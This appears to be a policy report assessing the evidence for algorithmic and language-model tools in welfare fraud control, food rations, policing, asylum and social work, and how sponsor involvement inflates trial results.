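Total savings beat expectations, although the hit rate fell short every year. Savings per incorrect claim rose by about 40% in the last year, which could reflect the new assumptions, a shift towards larger errors, or money from the previous year's reviews that DWP counted later. The published totals don't separate these possible causes.

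The programme cost about £358 million over the three years and saved an estimated £581 million, or £1.62 for every pound spent. That ratio will improve as completed reviews continue to save money. The government generally expected counter-fraud spending to save £3 for every pound spent, but it exempted DWP, which doesn't use the rate of return to judge its performance.

Universal Credit reviews found errors in 20% of claims in 2024–25, while DWP's annual random sample found them in 24%. DWP reasonably objects that these figures don't show targeting did worse than chance, because the sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger ones. It would be better to compare the targeted claims with the randomly chosen ones that DWP also sends through the same review process. The differences in hit rates and amounts found would show how much the targeting adds.

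### A fraud model with a control group

Simple rules, not machine learning, chose the claims for those reviews. As of July 2025, DWP was using only one machine-learning model on a large scale. It scores requests for Universal Credit advances, loans to new claimants waiting for their first payment. If a request scores above a threshold, the department pauses the payment until a caseworker has examined the evidence. Caseworkers also receive a random control group of requests, and they can't see the score or whether the model chose the case.

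The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the model is around three times as effective at identifying risky requests as a random control group. This comparison is much better designed than those most deployers use. Caseworkers don't know which requests the model flagged, so a high score can't influence their decisions.

The ratio alone doesn't show how often the model is wrong. If caseworkers rejected 1% of random requests, they would reject about 3% of flagged ones, so 97 of every 100 flagged requests would be legitimate. If they rejected 20% of random requests, only 40 of every 100 flagged requests would be legitimate. Flagged applicants with legitimate requests have to find more evidence and typically wait one extra day.

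The same document says the model "contributed to more than halving" the estimated scale of advances fraud. It probably did contribute, but only a little. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official, says the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, during which staff rejected about 7,000 requests it had flagged. That is at most about £700 per rejected request, not far above the average advance of £570, so the figure apparently doesn't rely on counting savings over a long assumed period.

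Schofield puts advances fraud at £20–85 million in 2021–22 and £0–60 million in 2024–25. The ranges overlap, so they don't establish how far fraud fell. Their midpoints differ by about £22 million a year, while the model directly saved about £1.5 million a year. The department credits its other controls with indirectly preventing far more. The model went live only in May 2022, so it can't explain any earlier fall.

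Schofield explains that these ranges are so wide because DWP has no formal programme of random sampling to measure advances fraud. But the model's control group is chosen at random, so DWP could probably use it to make a rough estimate, if the group is large enough and covers all types of request.

The National Audit Office found that DWP can't say what the model costs, because it doesn't separate that spending from its other data work. All data and analytics work received £73 million over three years. That total can't fairly be compared with one model's savings of £4.4 million, but without a separate figure nobody can show that the model pays for itself. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* also contrasts the model's small savings with the scale of the fraud.

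DWP overpaid £62 million in 2025–26 because it failed to take account of people's income from other benefits. It often pays those benefits itself, so it could save far more than the model has by using its own records better, without predicting anyone's behaviour.

The model also has a fairness problem, though perhaps a smaller one than the official reports suggest. It flagged people aged 45 and over more often than those aged 35 to 44, yet caseworkers were less likely to find fraud in the older group's requests, which is good evidence of excessive checks on older people. It also flagged foreign nationals more often than British ones. The department and its auditor treat this as a fault too, although caseworkers rejected flagged requests from both groups at about the same rate.

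A model that flags one group more often than another may not be biased. For example, if it flags 10% of requests in one group and 5% in another, and caseworkers reject 30% of the flagged requests in both, they confirm fraud in 3% of the first group and 1.5% of the second, so the model flags each group in proportion to the fraud that staff find there. Bias is still possible, because caseworkers may be harsher on foreign nationals and nobody examines most of the requests that the model passes. The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, inspected confidential material and was satisfied that the model doesn't use nationality as a risk factor, though other facts in a claim could still be related to nationality.

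### What happened to overpayments

The estimate of total overpayments is better evidence of DWP's results than its savings figures, because staff check a random sample of claims and don't have to assume how long an error would have lasted. Estimated overpayments fell from 12.4% of Universal Credit spending in 2023–24 to 9.7% in 2024–25 and 8.5% in 2025–26, the lowest since the benefit was fully introduced. The National Audit Office attributes most of the latest fall to less fraud involving earnings, such as undeclared self-employment income.

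This is a real improvement, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison. The department had suspended some checks during the pandemic, and overpayments would probably have fallen once it restored them. The advances model is too small to explain much of the change. Spending on Universal Credit also grew so fast that the amount overpaid rose from £6.4 billion in 2024–25 to £6.7 billion in 2025–26.

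DWP plans to use more machine learning. It cited Denmark to its auditors as an example of what is possible, saying the country has around 100 models for tackling fraud. The number of models is weak evidence of results. Lighthouse Reports found that, of the cases Denmark's national data unit flags, Copenhagen selects only 13% for further investigation.

In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and how many of those referrals had proved correct. The department answered that it doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). This is consistent with the advances model, which refers requests to caseworkers for review. The department gave no figures for those reviews, but said it had committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion by 2030–31. "Gross" normally means before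 subtracting the cost of achieving the savings.

The next month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a test of a model that helps choose claims for Targeted Case Review. Staff would still make every decision. DWP could learn a lot from this test by using the model to select a random half of the reviews and the existing rules to select the other half, then comparing the overpayments, underpayments and successful appeals in each. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026) found that the department pilots new ideas before expanding them but should apply good practice more consistently.

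### Fingerprints for food rations in Jharkhand

India's public distribution system sells heavily subsidized grain through local ration shops. Shopkeepers can steal grain by recording sales that never happened. To prevent this, states began requiring a member of each household to give a fingerprint, which the shop checks against Aadhaar, the national identity database.

Official savings estimates in India have counted the rations that governments no longer supply on ration cards they have cancelled as fake or duplicate. That treats every ration that stops as a theft prevented. Some of those rations belonged to people who were entitled to them:

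fall in spending = leakage stopped + food lost by eligible people

Suppose a state sends out 100 tonnes of grain a month, of which 80 reach eligible households and shopkeepers steal 20. After it introduces fingerprint checks, it sends 85 tonnes, of which 73 reach those households and 12 go missing. The state can correctly report that it supplies 15 tonnes less, but only eight of those tonnes come from reduced leakage. The other seven are food that eligible households no longer receive.

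In Jharkhand, one of India's poorest states, the government introduced fingerprint checks for food rations in randomly chosen areas first. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) compared what households received with and without the checks. It found that the checks alone did little to reduce theft, while households that had not linked their ration card to an Aadhaar number received less food.

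Corruption fell after a later reform, which the economists had to study without randomization. Officials began using the electronic sales records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have, and sent less to shops that should have had some left. Shops that had already sold or lost that grain then had less for their customers. Across the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point.

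Only part of the government's savings was therefore real, and the rest was a loss to people the programme was supposed to feed. "At some point" includes people who missed a single month, but even that can be serious for a household that depends on the grain. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute most of the harm to how the state managed the change, not to fingerprint checks as such. A slower introduction, with another way to collect food when a fingerprint failed, might have stopped much of the theft with less harm to eligible households. Officials could not have detected the problem from a savings figure, because savings would have risen as more people went without food.

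### Advice that caseworkers ignored

Employment offices have also used software to help staff choose between training courses, work placements and other programmes for unemployed people. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports a randomized trial of such a system in Switzerland. The system predicted how each jobseeker would fare after each available programme and suggested the one with the best predicted result. Half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices, selected at random, received the system, and they could still choose any programme.

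Caseworkers largely ignored the software's advice. J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland* summarizes the result as no effect on the choice of programme. The trial therefore couldn't establish whether the advice was good. It did show whether giving caseworkers the software would change anything, which is what an employment office would want to know first.

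When staff rarely follow a tool, a trial also needs far more people to detect its effect on outcomes. Suppose that following the advice raises a person's chance of finding work by 10 percentage points, from about 40%, but the tool changes only one choice in 20. The intention-to-treat effect is then 0.05 × 10, or half a percentage point. If every caseworker followed the advice, a trial would need roughly 400 people in each group to detect the effect with 80% power. If the tool changed one choice in 20, the trial would need about 150,000 in each group, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

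Giving staff stronger reasons to follow the advice makes sense only if the advice is good, and the system's predictions were open to the same winner's curse as GeoMatch's. An office could first test the advice on jobseekers for whom the caseworker has no strong preference, by choosing at random between the caseworker's choice and the software's.

Swiss officials' willingness to follow software seems to depend on the task. Placement officers in the refugee trial nearly always accepted the suggested canton, but they knew little about the newcomers' prospects in each place. Choosing a programme for someone they have met is more central to a caseworker's job. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* reports that caseworkers seem to have been hostile to such systems in every country that used or piloted them. Hostility isn't inevitable, since the Colorado child protection teams seem to have made good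 use of their score.

Kentucky's unemployment office gave its staff less choice. In the 1990s it used a score to predict how long each new claimant would stay on benefits, and required those with the highest scores to attend employment services or lose their payments. Offices filled places in these services from the top score band down. When the last band had more people than remaining places, offices chose people from that band at random.

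The economist Dan Black and colleagues used these lotteries as a trial. Claimants who were required to attend stopped claiming benefits sooner and earned more afterwards than those who were not selected. Many of them stopped when they learned of the requirement, before receiving any help, so the threat of compulsory services seems to account for much of the effect. Because they had a control group, Black and colleagues could also measure the savings in benefits directly, without assuming how long people would otherwise have claimed.

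The lotteries compared people with practically the same score, so the gain came from the requirement to attend rather than the prediction. The score could still have been useful if people with higher scores had gained more from attending. Black and colleagues looked for this across the score bands and found no evidence of it.

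## Language-model tools that promise to save staff time

The newest software in police stations, asylum offices and social work departments uses large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to draft reports, summarize interviews and write up visits rather than to score people. Vendors and deployers mostly claim that it saves staff time. Most of the published figures come from asking users how much time they think they saved. Results were much less favourable in the few studies that timed the work.

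### From a recording to a signed report

Draft One, made by the American body-camera company Axon, is the best-studied of these tools. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera. The officer enters the type of incident, its severity and whether there was an arrest, and a language model turns the transcript and these details into a narrative. The draft has gaps for the officer to fill and can include deliberate errors to find. The officer then edits the draft and confirms that it is accurate. Because the model works from audio, it misses anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned.

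The tool saves time only if checking the draft takes less time than writing the report would have:

net saving = time to write by hand − (time to draft + time to check + extra corrections later)

Suppose a report takes 25 minutes by hand. The software drafts it in one minute and the officer spends 14 minutes checking it, which saves 10 minutes. If one extra report in five comes back from a supervisor and takes 30 minutes to fix, the average saving drops to four minutes. A vendor who compared only the 25 minutes of writing with the one minute of drafting could still claim a 96% saving. An officer who signs without reading saves 24 minutes, so a time saving means little unless somebody also checks the quality of the reports.

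### Axon's figures

At Draft One's launch in April 2024, a police sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, said the time spent writing reports had fallen by 82%, according to Police Magazine. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that the criminologist Ian Adams thought the figure was flimsy because it came from officers' own estimates. According to KQED, Fort Collins later gave averages of eight minutes with the tool and 23 without, a 65% reduction.

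Axon's *More time for what matters* (2025) says Draft One had saved officers 2.2 million minutes across more than 100,000 reports, or about 22 minutes per report, and cites a user survey. It also lists what it calls independent studies, including reductions of 61% at a Florida sheriff's office and 50% in Campbell, California. These results came from agencies that were using or trying the product, and the post doesn't describe a comparison group for any of them. If officers used Draft One mainly for simple incidents, those reports would have been quicker to write anyway.

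### The trial in New Hampshire

Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, ran a trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, in spring 2024. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual, and registered their analysis in advance. They measured the time from opening each of 755 reports in the records system to submitting it. One author was a lieutenant in the department, which wanted to test the tool before adopting it fully. The study had no outside funding.

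The planned analysis found no significant effect, but the estimate was imprecise. Reports by officers with the tool took about 30 minutes less on average, with a 95% interval from 107 minutes less to 48 minutes more. Adams and colleagues had calculated that about 700 reports would be enough to detect a saving of 10 minutes, assuming a standard deviation of 47 minutes. The standard deviation in the trial was about 519 minutes, presumably because some officers left reports open for hours or days, but the paper still describes the study as well powered.

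An additional analysis is more informative because it uses the logarithm of the times, reducing the influence of the longest reports. It estimates a 2% saving, with an interval from about 20% less time to 20% more. This interval rules out a saving close to 82%, or even 50%, but not a modest one. A separate comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

The two sides may disagree partly because they timed different things. Draft One writes only the narrative, but officers also have to enter details of every witness, suspect and piece of evidence. If the narrative takes 20 minutes of a 50-minute report and the tool halves that, the whole report takes 20% less time, a reduction the trial could only just have ruled out. Many officers already used templates for common incidents, so they had less writing time to save.

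Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) report in *Writing at the speed of hype* that, after the trial, 48% of the officers who had used the tool said it had saved them time. In the transcript of RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams says this was "empirically not true." That goes too far, because some officers could have saved time while others lost it. But officers without the tool rated its effect on speed about as highly as those who had used it, which suggests that many of the answers reflected expectations.

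### Whether the reports are any good

In a later study described by the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, 92 experienced supervisors reviewed 80 police reports. Draft One helped write 20 of them, and the supervisors couldn't tell which. They rated the AI-assisted reports no better overall and significantly less accurate (p = 0.038). The accuracy result is fairly weak evidence, since accuracy was one of five separate ratings. It also reflects how accurate the reports seemed to the supervisors, not whether they matched what happened.

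Axon ran its own blind study, in which 24 outside experts each reviewed ten narratives. According to Adams and colleagues, it found better terminology and coherence, and about the same completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Neither study suggests a gain in quality large enough to make up for a lack of time savings.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months. The deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts had used up time saved on writing them, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. In *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) found a similar problem in England with version 1 of ADA, a tool that Hertfordshire police used to draft witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse.

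ADA wrote a statement in two or three minutes, but the work per incident increased by an average of 18.5 minutes. When a call led to an investigation, the call took six minutes longer and the paperwork 48 minutes longer. Other incidents took 14 minutes longer in total. The police supplied these figures. Nobody randomized the cases, so differences between them could explain part of the increase. Officers were also still learning to use an early version.

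Officers had to look for errors that were easy to miss. In one statement, ADA described a woman as of average height with brown hair, although the witness had given no description. In another, it wrote that a man had taken a phone from the witness's hand and ended an emergency call, whereas in the officer's version the man had knocked the phone away. Officers also had to keep earlier versions of the transcript and disclose them if a case went to court.

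### Summaries of asylum interviews

Britain's Home Office tested two tools for asylum caseworkers between May and December 2024. One summarizes asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The other answers questions about conditions in an applicant's country by searching official policy notes. Caseworkers still make the decision. Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* names the underlying model as ChatGPT-4.

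The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. These figures are better evidence than Axon's survey because they come from comparison groups, but the Home Office did not report assigning staff at random, and caseworkers logged their own times.

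The 23-minute figure also leaves out the time technical specialists spent reading every summary and removing the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete before caseworkers saw them. That time has to be subtracted from the saving, unless the check is dropped and caseworkers receive the faulty summaries. Some caseworkers said they saved little time because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from.

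Home Office reviewers checked the quality of a sample of decisions, and a similar proportion passed with and without each tool. The published note doesn't give the sample size or the pass rates, but the check could have missed a drop in quality that would matter to people who might be sent back to danger. Even if the reviewers had checked all 334 cases with summaries and all 95 without, and 85% of those without had passed, they could reliably have detected only a drop of about 12 percentage points or more.

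The Home Office recommended a full evaluation after deployment. When asked in March 2026 about the merits of using AI on asylum claims, a minister still cited the pilots' time savings of 23 and 37 minutes (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

### Notes of social workers' visits

Social workers spend at least 68% of their time on reading, writing and other text work, according to earlier research cited in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026). Tools such as Magic Notes record a conversation, transcribe it and draft the notes, which the social worker is supposed to correct. Vendors market them for administrative work, and councils hope they will give staff more time for the people in their care.

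The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers and managers about AI transcription tools at 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026). Many were enthusiastic and said the tools saved time. But the institute called the councils' approach to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* reports that councils were putting efficiency savings ahead of evidence on how the tools affected vulnerable people.

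The interviews can't establish how much time the tools save, since the institute also relied on staff accounts. They are better evidence about how staff check the notes. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers took full responsibility for the notes but disagreed about how reliable the tools were and what human review should involve. Two colleagues could therefore report very different savings from the same tool because one reads every line and the other skims. An invented detail that a reviewer misses could stay in a family's file for years.

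Research on similar tools for doctors makes some saving plausible. Nuffield Trust's *Ambient voice technology in health care* finds that these tools consistently reduce the time spent writing notes, but that much less is known about what happens with the time saved. One study cited by Adams found that they saved about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments but did not reduce after-hours work.

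### Two evaluations of the same office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot drafts emails, summarizes meetings and answers questions inside office software. The British government gave it to 20,000 staff in the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

That average comes from a survey in which 7,115 users chose a range of minutes saved per day. Analysts took the middle of each range and counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. The survey had no comparison group, and keen users were probably more likely to respond. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, while about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If the people who didn't respond saved half as much as those who did, the average would be about 18 minutes.

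The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same experiment and also ran its own study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For that study, 300 staff kept diaries of each task, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. Analysts counted the time as lost if the person hadn't used the output or had done the task only because they had Copilot. The analysts also timed 11 people doing set tasks, six with Copilot and five without.

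| Task | Saving in diaries | After adjustment | Timed difference with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an email | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 13 seconds faster |
| Summarizing research or reports | 96 minutes | 48 minutes | 29 minutes faster, more accurate |
| Analysing data | 120 minutes | 36 minutes | 4 minutes slower, less accurate |
| Making slides | 48 minutes | 0 | 8 minutes faster, much less accurate |

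The timed tests involved far too few people to give reliable averages, and the tasks were shorter than many real ones. Still, the email result is hard to reconcile with the diaries, in which people reported saving 12 minutes per email. People in the test took less than eight minutes to write one without Copilot.

Usage data raise a similar doubt about the 26-minute figure. The department's licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or about 1.1 a day. To save 26 minutes a day at that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes. A meeting summary might save that much, but help with an email probably wouldn't.

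The department found no robust evidence that time savings had improved productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed an improvement. These findings don't rule one out, because productivity was "not a key aim" of the study, which included little data on it and interviews with only six of those colleagues.

A third evaluation, by DWP (2026), surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day after adjusting for differences such as job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. The comparison group is a clear improvement, but staff had volunteered or been nominated for licences, and all the times were still their own estimates.

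### Why it can feel faster than it is

To report time saved, a person has to guess how long the task would have taken without the tool. Starting from a draft takes less effort than starting from a blank page, and people may mistake less effort for less time. The wait for a draft is also short and memorable, while corrections are spread over the day or made by somebody else. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found a similar gap between felt and measured time in a trial with software developers.

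Measured time also has faults. The Manchester measurements included time officers spent answering other calls, but not any time supervisors saved on review. They also couldn't show whether the work was less tiring. Some Copilot users with dyslexia, attention disorders or hearing loss described benefits that time measurements would miss.

### What tests of older models show in late 2026

Nearly all of these results come from models that are now old. 404 Media's *Here Is What Axon’s Bodycam Report Writing AI Looks Like* reports that Draft One launched on GPT-4 Turbo, and the Manchester trial's report describes the model as ChatGPT 4. The asylum pilots date from 2024, and the Copilot evaluations cover October 2024 to March 2025. There appears to be no newer randomized trial of police report drafting.

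Models in use in late 2026 are far more capable than those tested, so the 9% fault rate in asylum summaries and Copilot's poor data analysis are poor guides to how current models would perform. Newer systems might also fill in the forms around a police report, which could save more time than improving the narrative. Neither the null result from Manchester nor the Home Office's figure of 23 minutes can therefore establish whether today's tools save time.

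The problems with checking will probably last longer. Even a better model can't include something an officer saw if the recording didn't capture it, and the officer still has to vouch for the report in court. As errors become rarer, staff may check less carefully, which would save more time but let more of the remaining errors through. A new trial should therefore time the work and also compare a sample of finished reports with the original recordings.

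## How results change with who runs the study

Developers or deployers were involved in most of the trials described so far, including those of the Los Angeles patrol maps and the Swiss refugee placements. Trials of algorithmic tools alone can't show whether this involvement inflates results, because hardly any tool has been tested in several trials run by different people. Medicine, education and crime prevention have enough trials for reviewers to measure how results change with who runs the study.

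### Reviews in medicine, education and crime prevention

The largest body of evidence concerns drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared manufacturers' trials with other trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers cover more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other trials found that the product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would, by the first ratio. These ratios don't measure how much larger the reported benefits were. They may also partly reflect companies sponsoring trials of the drugs most likely to work.

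Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives but had different sponsors. A drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial, a gain of 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35. Differences in the trials' recorded characteristics didn't explain the gap.

A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, includes 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. This comparison can't show how trials without industry money would have turned out.

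In education, *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) used evaluations from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of education research. For the same programme, studies that the developer ran or funded found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did. The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* describes an earlier draft, which covered 96 independent studies and 73 developer studies of reading and maths programmes. Only 18 programmes had both kinds of study, and for those the developers' results were about 80% higher.

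The gap can be much wider for a single programme. Wilson, Marryat and Thompson examined trials of Triple P, a course that teaches parents to manage children's behaviour, in *Innovation, research integrity, and change*. In 34 trials with an author who had a financial interest, the median improvement was 0.55 standard deviations. In the five without one, the median was zero, but results ranged from −0.23 to 0.76. Two of those five tested a brief version for primary care. One trial that did have a financially interested author also tested a brief primary-care version and found no benefit, so the format may explain part of the gap. An earlier review by the programme's developer and colleagues, which defined involvement differently and included unpublished studies, found only a modest difference that was no longer significant after adjustment for other factors.

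Readers often can't tell which authors have a stake. *Disclosure of Financial Conflicts of Interests* (Eisner, Humphreys and colleagues, 2015) examined 134 articles that developers had co-written about four programmes for children and families, including Triple P. In 92 of them, the disclosure was missing, incomplete or partly misleading. Journals later corrected 65 of these. In 16 of those cases, the authors had submitted a disclosure and the journal had mishandled it.

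Crime programmes show a similar pattern. A 2005 meta-analysis of 300 randomized trials of programmes for individuals found consistently and substantially larger effects when the evaluators had a lot of influence over how the treatment was run. The same researchers found 12 earlier meta-analyses that had tested for this, and 11 also reported larger effects. However, influence over a treatment is different from a financial stake in it, and evaluators with influence may have made the programmes work better.

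### The full record of two nudge units

Nudges are small changes, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that steer people's choices without banning anything or adding much financial incentive. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) obtained the results of every trial, published or not, that two American government nudge units had run from 2015 to mid-2019. They compared the eligible trials with nudge trials in academic journals.

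| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 243 |
| People | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Effect detectable with 80% power (median) | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average rise in take-up | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

Take-up is the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged, such as getting a vaccination. The average effect in the journals was about six times the average in the full record.

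Small trials and selective publication together can produce a gap like this. An academic trial with the median power has a standard error of about 2.25 points, so its result is significant only if the estimate is at least 4.4 points. If a nudge's true effect is to raise take-up by 1.4 points, the few such trials that find a significant rise will overestimate it, at about 5.5 points on average. DellaVigna and Linos estimate, with a wide margin of error, that researchers write up and publish only about one in ten of the trials that have no significant result.

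In a 2020 draft, DellaVigna and Linos said that publication bias could account for the whole gap between the effects found by academics and by nudge units. In the final version (2022), they attribute about 70% of it to selective publication, made worse by low statistical power. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, since academics more often dealt with people in person, while nudge units mostly sent letters and emails.

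The nudge units were testing their own work and presumably wanted it to succeed, yet they produced the more modest results. They used large samples and recorded every trial, whatever the result. Academic involvement didn't raise the estimates either. The unit that worked without academics found an average effect of 1.7 points, compared with 1.0 in the other unit's trials that directly involved academics. A complete record may protect against inflated results better than an outside evaluator who publishes selectively.

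### The cynical view and the high-fidelity view

In *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials* (2009), the criminologist Manuel Eisner set out two explanations for developers' better results. One, the cynical view, is that evaluators who gain from success choose outcomes, analyses and publications that favour it. Eisner argued that the evidence could not rule out a substantial bias from such conflicts of interest. The evaluators needn't be dishonest, because people who believe in a product can easily find reasons to prefer the analysis that makes it look good.

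On the high-fidelity view, the larger effects in developers' own studies are real, because developers train staff properly and correct delivery when it slips, while outsiders often test a weaker version of the programme.

The drug trials are the best evidence for the cynical view, because a pill contains the same chemical whoever pays for the trial. Oostrom also found that publication bias was important. In education, Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers were more likely to leave disappointing results unpublished, which better teaching wouldn't explain.

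The results of Reconnecting Youth, an American programme for young people at high risk of drug use, do not fit the high-fidelity view well. Its developers reported benefits from a non-randomized study in which people refused the programme much more often than they refused to join the comparison group. Independent evaluators later found that the programme increased harmful behaviour, and did so more when staff followed it more closely.

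However, good delivery clearly matters in general. In a review of more than 500 studies of prevention programmes, well-delivered programmes had effects two to three times as large as poorly delivered ones. An independent trial of Project ALERT, a school drug-prevention course, at first found no effect on drug use. A later analysis found benefits where the adults leading the groups were more conscientious, sociable and confident. That analysis came after the disappointing result, so it deserves some caution, but it fits the high-fidelity view.

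The review closest to policing software covered 42 studies of police crime prevention, including hot-spot patrols. It found that effects were no larger when evaluators helped to design the strategy or solve problems with its delivery. This is some evidence against both views, since effects should be larger under either. But helping a police force to run a strategy is different from selling the force a product, so the review is only weak evidence about vendors' trials.

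Software varies more between trials than a pill does, but less than a parenting course. The code can be identical, but the training, the quality of the local data and the attention managers give the tool may differ. Both explanations probably apply to algorithmic tools, though the evidence for selective reporting is stronger.

### What a buyer should expect

If the ratio of 1.7 from education applied to algorithmic tools, which nobody has shown, a tool found to cut processing time by 10% in its developer's trial would show a cut of about 6% in an independent one. On the cynical view, the tool never achieved 10%, and paying for the developer's support won't recover the difference. On the high-fidelity view, the buyer can get the 10% by paying for the same training and supervision, and should include that cost when deciding whether the tool is worthwhile.

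A buyer who plans to install the tool without the developer's help should expect about 6%, whichever view is right. An authority that can't decide whether that help is worth buying could provide it to a random half of its offices and have an outsider measure the results in all of them.

### How a stake can change a result

**Choice of site.** A developer will prefer to run a trial in an office with keen managers and tidy records. If a tool saves 10% of staff time in the quarter of offices with the keenest managers and 2% in the rest, it will save 4% overall, but a trial run only in the keen offices will correctly show 10%. Pre-registration, blinding and outside data don't correct this. The evaluator would have to pick sites at random from the offices that might use the tool, or at least publish a list of those that declined.

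A new product looks better when it is compared with a weak alternative. The 7.4% fall in crime in Los Angeles, for example, came from comparing software-guided patrols with no patrols. Pre-registration lets readers see a weak comparison in advance but doesn't improve it.

An evaluator can also bias a comparison by dropping people from only one group. The Hechinger Report describes a reading study that excluded struggling pupils who didn't finish the programme but kept similar pupils in the control group. Suppose each group has 100 pupils with an average score of 50, and the 20 weakest in each average 30. Dropping those 20 from the treated group raises its average to 55, so a programme with no effect appears to add five points. An intention-to-treat analysis prevents this by counting everyone in their original group.

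**Choice of outcome.** Developers often write their own tests, which may cover material the control group was never taught. Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) includes Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin's analysis of 645 education studies. Effects were roughly twice as large on measures made by the experimenters as on independent ones. They were also about twice as large in small trials as in large ones, and in published articles as in unpublished reports. A later review, which according to EdCentral covered 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes, also found larger effects on tests made by people who might have a stake in the programme.

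Data from outside sources are the best protection against bias, because the developer can't tailor a hospital record or a tax return to the tool. Pre-registration prevents an evaluator from switching outcomes later, but the evaluator can still register one that favors the tool. Blinding matters most when someone has to judge the outcome, such as the quality of a report.

A study's result can depend on how long it tracks outcomes, because an early effect may fade. Bail scores in Texas reduced detention for no more than two months, so a six-week study would have missed the decline. DellaVigna and Linos note that the nudge units tended to measure outcomes over longer periods than the academics did, which may explain part of the difference in effects.

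Stopping a study when the results look good is a subtler problem. If an evaluator checks a useless tool's results ten times at regular intervals and stops as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive is about 19%. Pre-registration solves this if the plan fixes the end date or sets a stricter significance threshold for early checks. Outside data also make it easier for others to extend the follow-up.

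According to the British Psychological Society's *Seeing through the double blind*, industry-funded antidepressant trials were split almost evenly between positive and negative results, but the negative ones went unpublished. A company can similarly call a failed education trial a "pilot" and not publish it. Pre-registration reveals a missing trial only if somebody checks the register and asks for the results. Blinding doesn't solve this problem, and outside data help only if another researcher can find out which cases received the tool.

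Researchers had written up only 16 of the nudge units' 126 trials in academic papers, and those 16 were a favourable selection, with statistically significant results over-represented. The bias was much smaller than in the journals, because the units' large samples made it less likely that chance would inflate an estimate.

A fair trial can still have a misleading summary. The Cochrane review found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others. Yet sponsored studies reported satisfactory blinding more often and did about as well on other standard checks for bias. A buyer therefore can't assume that a technically sound trial is free of the sponsor's influence.

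Publishing a full protocol may not be enough either. Among the highly cited industry trials, 90% of those with a published protocol favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A protocol helps only if readers compare it with the final paper.

### When outside evaluators get it wrong

Outsiders can miss a real benefit because they lack access to the data or don't understand how staff use the tool. The researchers who studied Allegheny's child protection scores, for example, had to withdraw a finding after the county told them about errors in the data it had supplied. Outsiders may also test a tool before its developer has fixed basic problems, and a poor result at that stage could end a project that would later have worked.

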